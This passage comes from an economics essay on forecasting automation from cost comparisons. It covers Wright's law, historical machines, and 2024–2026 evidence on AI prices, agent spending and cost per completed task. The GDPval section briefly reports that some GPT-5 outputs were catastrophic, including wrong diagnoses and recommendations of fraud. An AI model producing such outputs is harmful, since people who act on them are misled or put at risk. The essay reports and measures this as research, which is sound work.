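Here X is total production to date, and A and b come from past data. If b is 0.32, each doubling of production cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. The general form of *Moore's law* instead predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) disputes their statistical model, which assumed that costs return to a fixed trend after a shock. It proposes instead a model in which a shock shifts all later costs.

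Way and colleagues used a version of Wright's law that also estimates its own margin of error. In earlier tests of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. But when Way and colleagues tested it on solar power, wind and batteries, they supplied the actual production figures for the years being forecast. A forecaster has to guess those figures, and can still go wrong by assuming the volume of work is fixed.

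*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested forecasts from experts and formulas against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The middle forecasts from both were too high for five of the six. The formulas did better overall, and their ranges included the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the climate research centre CMCC, one of the researchers warns that it covered related technologies over a single period. Similarly, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind experts' cost forecasts in 2020 were about half as high as those made in 2015, partly because costs had fallen so much in between.

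These results are an imperfect guide to labour-saving machines. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are unusual, because the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly the same for decades, according to Way and colleagues. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Assuming a fixed price would therefore have been about right for most technologies. Solar and wind power also had strong government support, which Meng and colleagues think helps explain why their costs fell faster than forecast.

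Electricity is also nearly the same product whatever generates it, so a buyer mostly needs to know its cost per unit, whereas a machine translation may be cheap and still unusable. Fossil fuel prices, which other energy sources compete with, show no clear trend over 140 years. Wages, which automation competes with, have risen a great deal over the long run and have sometimes collapsed in particular trades.

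Technologies also differ in how much work each installation needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that experts estimate future costs poorly but can reliably judge how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer. Researchers used such ratings to predict costs for solar and wind power, and the predicted ranges overlapped closely with what happened. An adding machine was a standard product like a solar panel, but engineers had to fit each automatic exchange to its city's network, so the total cost of an exchange probably fell more slowly than the price of its switches.

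### Which errors moved the verdict most?

Some of the errors can be ranked by how far they changed a figure in the comparison.

| What the comparison missed | Case | What it changed | Size of the change | How the machine looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, cheaper machines | Computing, 1940s to 1950s | Cost relative to wages | 45 times lower | Too expensive |
| Extra output | Electric motors | Saving as a share of total cost, from 0.75% to 8% | 11 times higher | Too expensive |
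| Output that is easier to read | Machine translation | Break-even number of readers, from 17.5 to 83 | 4.7 times higher | Too expensive |
| Half the capacity standing idle | Ring spindles, count 10 | Yearly return, from 12% to 3.3% | 3.6 times lower | Too cheap |
| Maintenance and capital | Telephone exchange, 6,000 lines | Yearly saving, from £4,680 to £1,520 | 3.1 times lower | Too cheap |
| Converting the mill | Ring spindles, count 10 | Yearly return, from 26% to 12% | 2.2 times lower | Too cheap |
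| A change in weavers' pay | Power loom | Break-even speed, between 33 and 70 picks | 2.1 times | Either, depending on whether pay rose or fell |

The ranking is rough, because doubling a return is not equivalent to halving a cost. Computing is also an extreme case, and the power loom allows a fairer comparison between the effects of wages and of better machines. The boom in weavers' pay added 55 pence to the price of a hand-woven piece of cloth. A rough extension of Allen's cost model suggests that raising loom speed from 35 to 200 picks a minute, as loom-makers did by 1860, cut the cost of a power-woven piece by about 75 pence at constant prices. The improvement in looms therefore mattered somewhat more than the boom in pay, and unlike the boom it did not reverse.

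Errors that make a machine look too cheap can add up quickly. Converting the mill and then running it at half capacity cut the return on ring spindles nearly eightfold. Buyers bear these costs in the first few years, whereas the machine improves over decades. The same comparison can therefore overstate the case for buying a machine now and understate its long-term prospects.

No comparable figure exists for the error of treating the volume of work as fixed. The error can be very large in a forecast of total sales, as it was for computers, but for a single buyer, more work only spreads the capital cost over more output.

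### Did self-interest produce the refusals?

Perhaps people who refused machines had a stake in the old method and used the cost comparison only as an excuse. *How predictable is technological progress?* lists vested interest, herding and reliance on the same information among the reasons expert forecasts go wrong.

AT&T is a good test because many of its interests favoured automation. Regulation rewarded spending on equipment, and the company made its own. It still took decades to convert to automatic exchanges. Self-interest may better explain why it removed them from some of the companies it bought.

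Lancashire mill owners bought ring frames for coarse yarn and mules for fine yarn, switching at about the fineness where the two cost the same. A general attachment to mules would not produce that pattern. Weavers, who had a stake in the old method, refused to mind many more looms for the same pay. Their refusal made automatic looms less profitable, so the owners' calculations were correct and also reflected the weavers' interests.

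Vested interest is not needed to explain forecasts that are too pessimistic about a machine, because formulas make the same error. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of energy forecasts, formulas such as Wright's law also gave costs that were too high for five of the six technologies.

Self-interest also distorts comparisons in the machine's favour. Burroughs chose the task used in its test of adding machines, and the director of the Georgetown project predicted usable machine translation within five years. Factory managers who wanted new equipment exaggerated its benefits to get past high hurdle rates. Self-interest probably influenced which costs and benefits people counted, but surviving records are much better evidence of their calculations than of their motives.

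## How have the 2024 cost arguments against AI held up?

Two cost comparisons from 2024 gave reasons to expect that AI would replace workers slowly. Researchers at MIT estimated that most firms were too small to pay for adapting AI to their own visual tasks, and Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs argued that AI was too expensive to replace low-wage workers. Covello was largely wrong about how prices would change. The MIT estimate has held up better, but others have applied it to far more work than the researchers studied.

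### The cost of checking a bakery's ingredients

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked which visual tasks American firms could save money by automating with *computer vision*, software that interprets images. From a government database of more than 19,000 work tasks, they picked 420 that such software might do, such as reading medical scans or inspecting goods for damage. They surveyed people who knew each task about how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of an equally accurate system.

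"Beyond AI Exposure" (2024) assumes engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build and install a computer vision system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Data and training cost extra, and their cost rises steeply with the accuracy required. The paper adds up these costs over five years and compares the total with the pay for the time workers spend on the task.

The paper's example is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. That time costs about $14,000 a year, or about $64,000 over five years after discounting at 5 per cent. Engineering alone for a system to automate the checking would cost about $2.9 million over the same period, so the system could break even only in a firm with at least 220 bakers. Computing would add little to the cost, at most $240 a year for five bakers by the paper's formula.

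### What the 23 per cent measures

Visual tasks of this kind account for 1.6 per cent of pay in American businesses outside farming. Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would save money by automating tasks worth about 0.4 per cent of all pay, or 23 per cent of the pay for visual tasks when calculated before rounding. This 23 per cent, their headline figure, assumes that each firm builds its own system at roughly the prices of 2022 and 2023. It does not cover writing, talking, calculating or any other work.

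The share is higher in their other scenarios.

| Scenario | Share of visual-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much to the firm as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team does the engineering | 49% |
| One system serves the whole economy | 88% |
| System costs fall by 10% a year | Under 50% in 2042 |
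| System costs fall by 50% a year | About 50% in 2026 |

A supplier that sold one system to many firms could spread the engineering cost over all of them. The researchers doubted this would happen quickly, because the supplier would have to win over many reluctant customers and obtain their private data. They expected job losses to be substantial but gradual. Even if costs halved every year, firms would automate at most 6 to 8 per cent of visual-task pay in any one year. By comparison, about 11 per cent of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, though new jobs more than replaced them.

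*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to workers. It estimates that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for about 11 per cent of visual-task pay, mostly through partial automation. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23 per cent, because the 2024 study treated each task as either fully automated or not automated at all. The share again rose sharply when one system served the whole economy.

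### From visual tasks to jobs in general

MIT itself was early to stretch the result to cover jobs. *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor* (2024), a notice from its Initiative on the Digital Economy, said that AI would displace only a quarter of potential "tasks–and jobs" in the near term. Press reports in 2026 presented the 23 per cent as a finding about jobs in general. The study did count jobs, and found that 8 per cent had at least one visual task worth automating. But such tasks make up only 2 to 30 per cent of any occupation, so automating one would rarely replace a worker.

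The number gained more influence when Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to forecast AI's effect on the American economy. He had first circulated the paper in 2024. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. As the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* explains, he started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and multiplied it by the 23 per cent:

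0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

AI would therefore do slightly under 5 per cent of tasks profitably within ten years. MIT's Sloan business school reports that he expected this to raise GDP by about 1 per cent over the decade.

The 20 per cent comes from a study of language models, but the 23 per cent comes from a study of custom-built vision systems. Acemoglu also applied a figure based on costs around 2023 to a whole decade, in effect assuming that AI would not get cheaper. AT&T's chief engineer made a similar assumption about automatic exchanges in 1910. Using the 49 per cent from the low-cost scenario would have roughly doubled Acemoglu's estimated productivity gain, and using the 88 per cent would have nearly quadrupled it.

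*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also faults him for claiming to cover all of AI's economic effects while leaving out the most important ones. His forecast runs to about 2034, so it may still prove roughly right, but the 23 per cent figure gives it little support.

### Covello's objection and his colleagues' replies

In Goldman Sachs' *Gen AI* (2024), Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, questioned whether technology companies and others would earn back the more than $1 trillion they were preparing to spend on AI equipment. He argued that AI was so expensive that it would have to solve complex problems to justify its cost, and that it wasn't designed to do so. He thought using it to replace low-wage workers made even less sense. His team had found that AI could update historical data in the team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He also thought costs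 might not fall as far as many people expected.

Covello contrasted AI with the early internet, which was a cheaper alternative from the start, as when online booksellers undercut shops. But power looms and automatic telephone exchanges also cost at least as much at first as the workers they were meant to replace. AI's high starting price was therefore less unusual than he suggested, and a poor guide to how widely people would eventually use it.

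Covello's colleague Joseph Briggs, an economist, agreed that automating many tasks was not yet cost-effective. But he expected costs to fall, as they often do with new technologies, and he expected AI to eventually automate about a quarter of all work tasks. So Briggs accepted much of Covello's decision claim but rejected his forecast claim. Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, who analysed software and internet companies, thought the spending was in line with earlier technology booms, although nobody had yet found the application that would justify it.

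### How fast has AI become cheaper?

The research group Epoch AI has measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five *benchmarks* (standard tests for AI models) covering maths, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

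One of the benchmarks is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on it for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average, because prices fall fastest just after a score first becomes possible. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

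The testing company Artificial Analysis runs models through a set of benchmarks and records the average cost per task. In late September 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $3.26 a task (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026). Seven weeks later GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15 per cent of the cost, or roughly 49 cents a task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

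Astra's successor was only 20 per cent cheaper per *token*, the small unit of text by which companies charge for using a language model. A buyer who always wanted OpenAI's strongest model therefore saw prices fall much less than one who was satisfied with a model that matched September's best score.

Suppose one model answers a question for $1, and a new model does equally well for 10 cents. The lowest price of an answer has fallen by 90 per cent, but someone tracking only the old model's price, which is still $1, will see no change.

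Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared ways of measuring price changes using more than 21,000 list prices. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell by about 7 per cent a year. Across the whole range of models on sale, Zhu estimated that the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, though the estimate has a wide range of uncertainty, from about 10 to 59 per cent. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used other data and methods and found a fall of about 70 per cent a year. Both studies attribute the decline to new models rather than price cuts on old ones.

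The table applies these rates to the sixfold cost gap that Covello reported in June 2024. It assumes that AI use made up the whole cost and that wages stayed the same.

| What the researchers followed | Source | Yearly fall in price | When a sixfold gap would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own price | Zhu | 7% | About 2050 |
| Price per token at fixed capability | Zhu | 40% | End of 2027 |
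| Price at fixed capability | Zhang and colleagues | 70% | End of 2025 |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | Roodman and Bye | 92% | Early 2025 |

The last row is closest to what Covello's team would have paid, since a buyer with one task can switch to the cheapest model that does it well enough. Firms that have built a model into their software and tested it carefully will probably switch more slowly. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily change models, a leading model loses half its share of programming use in about nine weeks but keeps its share of translation use.

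### Why the rates differ between tasks

In Epoch's data, prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths and 7- to 10-fold for games. Rates can also differ widely within one subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

The age of a capability explains some of this. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when a model first reaches a new score, until competition and better technology lower the price. Different benchmarks, and different scores on the same benchmark, are at different points in that process. Developers may also have put more effort into maths, where a computer can easily check answers.

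Another possible reason is that some models were trained on the questions. Zhu tested nine benchmarks for signs of this and found them in six. Leaving out those six cut the estimated rate of decline by about half under two of three statistical treatments.

Prices may also fall because AI companies are selling at a loss. Nils Lehr argued in a comment on Epoch's article that the decline would look much slower if the figures included the companies' losses. Unlike a fall due to better technology, some of this fall could reverse if investors stopped covering those losses.

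### A test score and a finished job

An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, and the examiner already knows the right answer. At work, somebody has to find the relevant information, give it to the model and decide whether to trust the result. If the model gets 75 per cent of answers right, the employer still needs to know which answers are correct.

Suppose a clerk paid $30 an hour takes six minutes to handle a query, at a cost of $3. Now a model drafts each answer for 30 cents, and the clerk spends two minutes checking it, which costs $1. The clerk then redoes the quarter of the answers that are wrong, which adds an average of 75 cents per query and brings the total to $2.05. If the price of the draft falls by more than 99 per cent, to 0.04 cents, the query still costs $1.75, only 15 per cent less. The US Air Force's machine translations had the same problem in the 1960s,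 because the computer was only a small part of their cost.

Better models can reduce that remaining cost by making fewer mistakes, so the clerk has less to redo and may not need to check everything. There is less evidence on this than on prices. Zhu found no reliable decline in the price per completed task at fixed capability. The token counts used for that result all came from mid-2026, and Zhu says the data cannot test Epoch's finding.

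### What remains of Covello's argument

Covello's claim that AI isn't designed for complex problems was wrong. Models now pass a PhD-level science exam for a fraction of a cent a question. Artificial Analysis also tests how well they carry out scientific research, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November 2026. Covello's doubts that costs would fall have also proved wrong for buyers who can switch models, although companies' total AI bills were rising in 2026.

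At $15 an hour, 49 cents pays for about two minutes of a person's time. AI can therefore compete on cost with low-wage desk work if the results need little checking. The cost of replacing cleaners, cooks and warehouse workers is hard to estimate from the price of a language model because their jobs are physical. Covello's argument remains largely untested for those jobs.

His question about when the spending will pay off for investors is also still open, and he was still asking it in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘At some point you’ve got to make money’*). Falling prices make AI cheaper to use but can make it harder for developers to recover what they spend. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96 per cent in a year. But total revenue there grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the typical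 leading model still on sale after a year earned almost as much as before.

### Would cheaper computing help the bakery?

A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would save the bakery at most about $220 a year, while the engineering would cost about $2.9 million. The price falls since 2024 therefore barely affect the MIT researchers' claim about the decision to automate, at least for a firm that has to build its own vision system. Their forecast that automation would be gradual depends more on whether firms keep needing custom systems.

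Svanberg and colleagues expected the 2024 cost arguments against AI to hold up. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and they doubted that the developer of a general model would ever have the data to do this. They also suspected that progress in general models would slow because training costs were rising quickly. The slowdown has not happened. General models have kept improving, and the price of a given capability has fallen.

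In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the researchers describe two phases of automation. Firms first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then the rest once AI becomes much cheaper or is sold in new ways. Language AI is already sold in a new way, since firms can pay for models by the token without building anything of their own. Zhu's data cover 3,208 of these models from 86 providers. The 2024 paper noted that language skills transfer between settings more easily than visual ones, but still predicted that many firms would need custom training.

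It is less clear whether general models can replace custom vision systems. Artificial Analysis (2026) has language models control a simulated humanoid robot in household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes. A model that did well could adapt to a new workplace without the custom training the MIT researchers priced. It would also have to be reliable, because about 40 per cent of the visual tasks in their study require accuracy above 95 per cent.

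If a general model could judge the bakery's ingredients from photographs and cost $5,000 to set up, the bakery would recover the money in a little over four months. This assumes the bakers would no longer spend time on the check, but somebody would still have to take the photographs.

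## Do AI agents cost more than the staff who use them in 2026?

AI agents probably don't cost more than the staff who use them at most companies, judging by the few public figures. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In 2026 one software company was spending nearly 10 per cent as much on running AI models as on its engineers, and Uber limited such spending to roughly 11 per cent of a typical engineer's pay. Whether an agent does a particular job more cheaply than a person depends mostly on how often it fails and how long somebody spends checking its work.

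### What the reports of spring 2026 measured

In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quoted the remark but did not say what the computing was for. According to Sharon Goldman's *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (2026), the team's work includes research on graphics and speech recognition and the development of Nemotron, a family of language models that Nvidia gives away. More than 500 technical staff work on these models, according to Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*.

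Developing such models takes large numbers of chips that cost over $30,000 each, so much of the bill was probably for training and experiments. A telescope can also cost more than the astronomers who use it, but that doesn't mean they could do its work for less. Catanzaro's staff wanted more chips, which suggests that the computing made them more productive. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’*, nevertheless treated Catanzaro's remark as evidence that AI in general cost more than workers, and cited the MIT estimate about visual tasks as support.

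Uber spent more on AI than it had planned. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in April that the company had already used up its AI budget for 2026. Angelo (2026) reports in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* that this budget was for coding tools, and that Uber had encouraged their use by ranking teams on how much they used them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

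Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculated that an engineer who reached the cap on two tools would spend $36,000 a year, about 11 per cent of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's American software engineers. Even at the cap, the tools would be cheaper than hiring more engineers if they raised useful output by more than 11 per cent.

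Goldman Sachs wrote in a research note that many companies were overrunning their first AI budgets "by orders of magnitude". Its analysts had met 40 companies, according to The Stack, a technology publication that saw the note. The figure of 10 per cent of engineering pay came from only one of them, though the analysts expected its AI costs to equal its engineering pay soon. Tech Brew's *AI is so expensive that humans look cheap again* attributed the figure to "some software companies" and suggested that human labour might now be cheaper. But a company that budgeted 1 per cent of engineering pay for AI could spend ten times that and still spend only a tenth as much on AI as on engineers.

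A firm can spend more on AI than on payroll and still do the work for less than it would without AI. Suppose it pays ten engineers $200,000 each, or $2 million, and later produces the same software with four engineers and $1 million of AI. The AI bill is now larger than the $800,000 payroll, but the total has fallen to $1.8 million. The chief executive of the start-up Swan AI boasted about his large AI bill for this reason, saying that the company was "scaling with intelligence, not headcount".

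Angelo also cites a report that Microsoft was cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, because of the cost. Microsoft was moving its engineers to its own product, GitHub Copilot, so it may have had reasons besides cost.

### Why bills rise when tokens get cheaper

The consultancy Bain found that the price per token halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450 per cent (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price means spending 2.75 times as much.

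An Uber engineer, Uday Kiran Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, splits the company's spending on agents into six terms:

spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A *session* is one conversation with an agent, a *turn* is an instruction and the work that follows from it, and a *request* is a single call to the model. Because the terms multiply, spending rises 7.6-fold at a constant price if the first five each grow by 50 per cent. Even if the price fell by 80 per cent, the bill would still be about 50 per cent higher.

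Tokens per request grow because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. If each request adds 10,000 tokens, ten requests use 550,000 tokens in total and twenty use 2.1 million, so doubling the number of requests nearly quadruples the total. Providers discount text they have recently stored by up to 90 per cent. At Uber the stored text used to expire after five minutes, so the company paid full price again whenever an engineer took a longer break. It now pays more to store the text for an hour.

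Reasoning models cost more because they write out long workings before they answer, and providers charge several times as much for tokens a model writes as for those it reads. An agent may also retry a failed step or start other agents to work on parts of the job. Many users switch to the newest and most expensive model as soon as it comes out, and cheaper AI leads companies to try tasks they would previously have left undone.

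Forecasters expect this pattern to continue. Angelo reports that the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by nearly 90 per cent between 2025 and 2030, while Goldman Sachs expects agents to increase token use 24-fold by 2030. If both were right and providers passed on the whole saving, spending would still rise about 2.4-fold. Gartner doubts providers will pass on all of it.

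### What did Uber get for its money?

Between February and August 2026, the number of people using agents at Uber each week grew sevenfold and their weekly requests grew 9.4-fold. Medisetty says total spending had been fairly stable since April. For one model that Uber tracked throughout, the cost per session fell 52 per cent from its June peak.

Uber cut costs mainly by reducing waste. It gave routine subtasks to cheaper models, lowered the default amount of reasoning and shortened long conversations automatically. It also let agents write short programs to fetch data, so the model no longer had to read every intermediate result. In one test, fetching 50 rows from a large table took 1.4 million tokens the old way and 900 with a program. Neppalli Naga also credited experiments with models that anyone can download (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*). Engineers now have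 one allowance across all tools instead of a separate limit for each, and they can exceed it with a manager's approval.

These figures show that Uber got more requests for its money, but they don't measure how much work was finished. Agents now contribute to more than 70 per cent of the code changes that Uber's engineers submit. Yet in May its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect such statistics with more useful features for customers. Uber tracks the cost of each code change it accepts, which would be better evidence, but it has not published the results.

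Some companies encouraged waste. Semafor cites a report that Amazon employees were giving an agent unnecessary tasks to raise their usage scores. Heavy use can still be worthwhile. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) reports data from the software company Jellyfish showing that the developers who used AI most were twice as productive but consumed ten times the resources. If AI caused the whole difference in productivity, heavy use lowered the cost per unit of output as long as an ordinary user's AI cost less than one-eighth of that person's pay. But more productive developers may also be keener on AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

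### The cost of a completed task

An employer choosing between an agent and a person needs to know the *cost per completed task*, which is everything spent to get one acceptable result, including failed attempts and human checking. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured the parts of this cost for OpenAI's models. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

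A person took 6.7 hours on average to complete a task, at a cost of $361. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, cost about 76 cents, or 474 times less. But graders judged its work at least as good as the person's only 39 per cent of the time, and checking it took almost two hours and cost $86.

If the model tries once and a professional checks the result and redoes any failures, as in the earlier example of the clerk, the average cost is

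C = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the cost of using the model, R is the cost of checking, w is the model's success rate and H is the cost of doing the task by hand. With GPT-5 the total is 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, which is only 15 per cent less than the $361 cost of doing the task by hand.

| How the task gets done | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|
| Professional works alone | $361 |
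| GPT-5 tries once, then a professional checks and redoes failures | $307 |
| Same, but the model is free | $306 |
| Same, but checking takes half as long | $264 |
| Same, but the model succeeds 71% of the time | $191 |
| Same, with both faster checking and 71% success | $148 |

OpenAI reported a success rate of about 71 per cent on this benchmark for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. An improvement of that size saves $116 a task, while making GPT-5 free would save less than a dollar. Trying a model first saves money only if its success rate exceeds (M + R) / H, or 24 per cent here. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, so using it would have cost more than having the professional do the work alone.

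The cost also depends on the employer's standards. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a person, they rated only about 29 per cent of it as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but not as good as the person's. An employer willing to accept any usable result would therefore have had a success rate of about 82 per cent and a cost of about $151 a task.

Skipping the check would save far more, but it would be risky. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures, or just under 2 per cent of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. An employer who used every result unchecked would save $360 a task, but would lose the whole saving if catastrophic failures cost about $20,000 each on average.

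The study leaves out the cost of checking people's work, which many employers also pay for, and this makes the model look worse. The clear, complete instructions make the model look better, since GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. OpenAI has an interest in favourable results, although graders in the study preferred the work of a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, to GPT-5's.

### Longer freelance projects

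*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on much longer jobs. It used 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, including animations, building designs and video games. On average, each project had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best of the six agents succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000.

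A client who gave every project to that agent first would have saved about $7 a project in freelancers' fees. The evaluators needed about 11 minutes to judge each piece of work, which would cost around $4 at the freelancers' average hourly rate. That leaves $3 to pay for the agent. A client would take longer to check the work, because the evaluators had a finished human version to compare with the agent's.

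The agents in both studies date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably better, so these success rates are out of date. Mazeika and colleagues also proposed a measure for tracking such progress, *autoflation*, which is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls if the client uses AI wherever its work is acceptable and cheaper.

### Do longer tasks cost agents more per hour?

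The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent succeeds at 50% of the time. Time horizons have been growing exponentially, but in December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether this was partly because developers were spending more on each task.

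Ord used a METR chart that showed how each model's horizon grew as METR allowed more spending on it. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's earlier o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, and concluded that practical use of agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend. He warned that the chart's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

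His method probably overstates the cost for another reason. The spending limit on the chart applies to every task in the test, including the longest. To reach a horizon of 1.6 hours, GPT-5 has to complete some four-hour tasks, so the limit must be high enough to cover those. Dividing that limit by 1.6 hours therefore assigns the cost of a long task to a shorter one. METR's records of individual attempts suggest that the one- to two-hour tasks GPT-5 completed typically cost $1.29 each, whereas the chart implies a limit of more than $10.

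In the same records, successful attempts near each model's horizon cost about 3 per cent of what a person would, and this share has not risen in newer models. Horizons doubled about every three months even when the calculation counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay. Longer tasks cost more whether an agent or a person does them.

These records are better evidence than the chart because they give the cost of each attempt, but they don't cover everything an employer would pay for. The 3 per cent figure leaves out failed attempts. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions, so they involve little of the checking that made up most of the cost of trying GPT-5 in OpenAI's study.

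Failures could also make long tasks expensive even if each attempt is cheap. Suppose an agent costs $4 for each hour of human work it attempts, and its chance of success halves with every two hours of task length. It completes half of its two-hour tasks, so each hour of completed work costs $8. It completes only one in 32 of its ten-hour tasks, which raises the cost to $128 an hour, more than the engineer's $120.

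The agent is therefore cheaper only for tasks shorter than about 9.8 hours. If its price falls tenfold, the break-even point rises to 16.5 hours. It rises further, to 19.6 hours, if the price stays the same but the agent's chance of success halves every four hours instead of every two. The example assumes that the agent starts again from scratch after each failure and that somebody notices failures at no cost. An agent that can find and fix its own mistakes would do better.

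### Why some companies brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person. But it kept the assistant, which it said later that year was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

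Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work would remain. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated system to answer calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank reversed the cuts, apologised, and admitted it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed.

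## How should a forecaster correct a cost comparison when predicting AI adoption?

A forecaster should start from the cost of a completed task, separate the part that is falling quickly from the part that isn't, and project each part separately, with a range. The forecaster can then allow for changes in pay and in the amount of work, consider new firms separately from established ones, and add the time firms need to reorganise. The price of AI computing is falling so fast that the forecast now depends mostly on the other costs and on how long firms take to reorganise.

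### What belongs in the cost of a task?

Commonwealth Bank went wrong partly by treating calls its system answered as problems solved, which they may not be. Similarly, telephone operators did much more than connect calls. A forecaster should therefore compare the cost per completed task, plus a share of the firm's spending on setting up the system.

Suppose a person completes a task for $50. For each accepted result, an AI system costs $400 in computing, $20 in checking by a person and $10 in *integration* (connecting the system to the firm's records and software). The total is $430, or 8.6 times what the person costs. Falling AI prices reduce only the $400 computing cost.

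### How long until the costs cross?

If a machine costs R times as much as the worker and its cost falls by a factor of g each year, it costs R / g^t times as much after t years. The two costs are equal when g^t = R, so the crossing time is

t = ln R / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A machine that costs ten times as much as the worker breaks even after 3.3 years if its cost halves every year. If its cost falls 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman and Bye measured for AI, it breaks even after about 0.9 years.

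The formula holds wages constant. To include a steady rise in wages, a forecaster can multiply g by the yearly growth factor of wages, which is 1.03 if wages grow by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, the machine whose cost halves every year reaches break-even less than two months sooner. But for a machine whose cost falls by only 3 per cent a year, the same wage growth cuts the wait from about 76 years to 38. General wage growth therefore matters much less for AI than it did for slowly improving machines.

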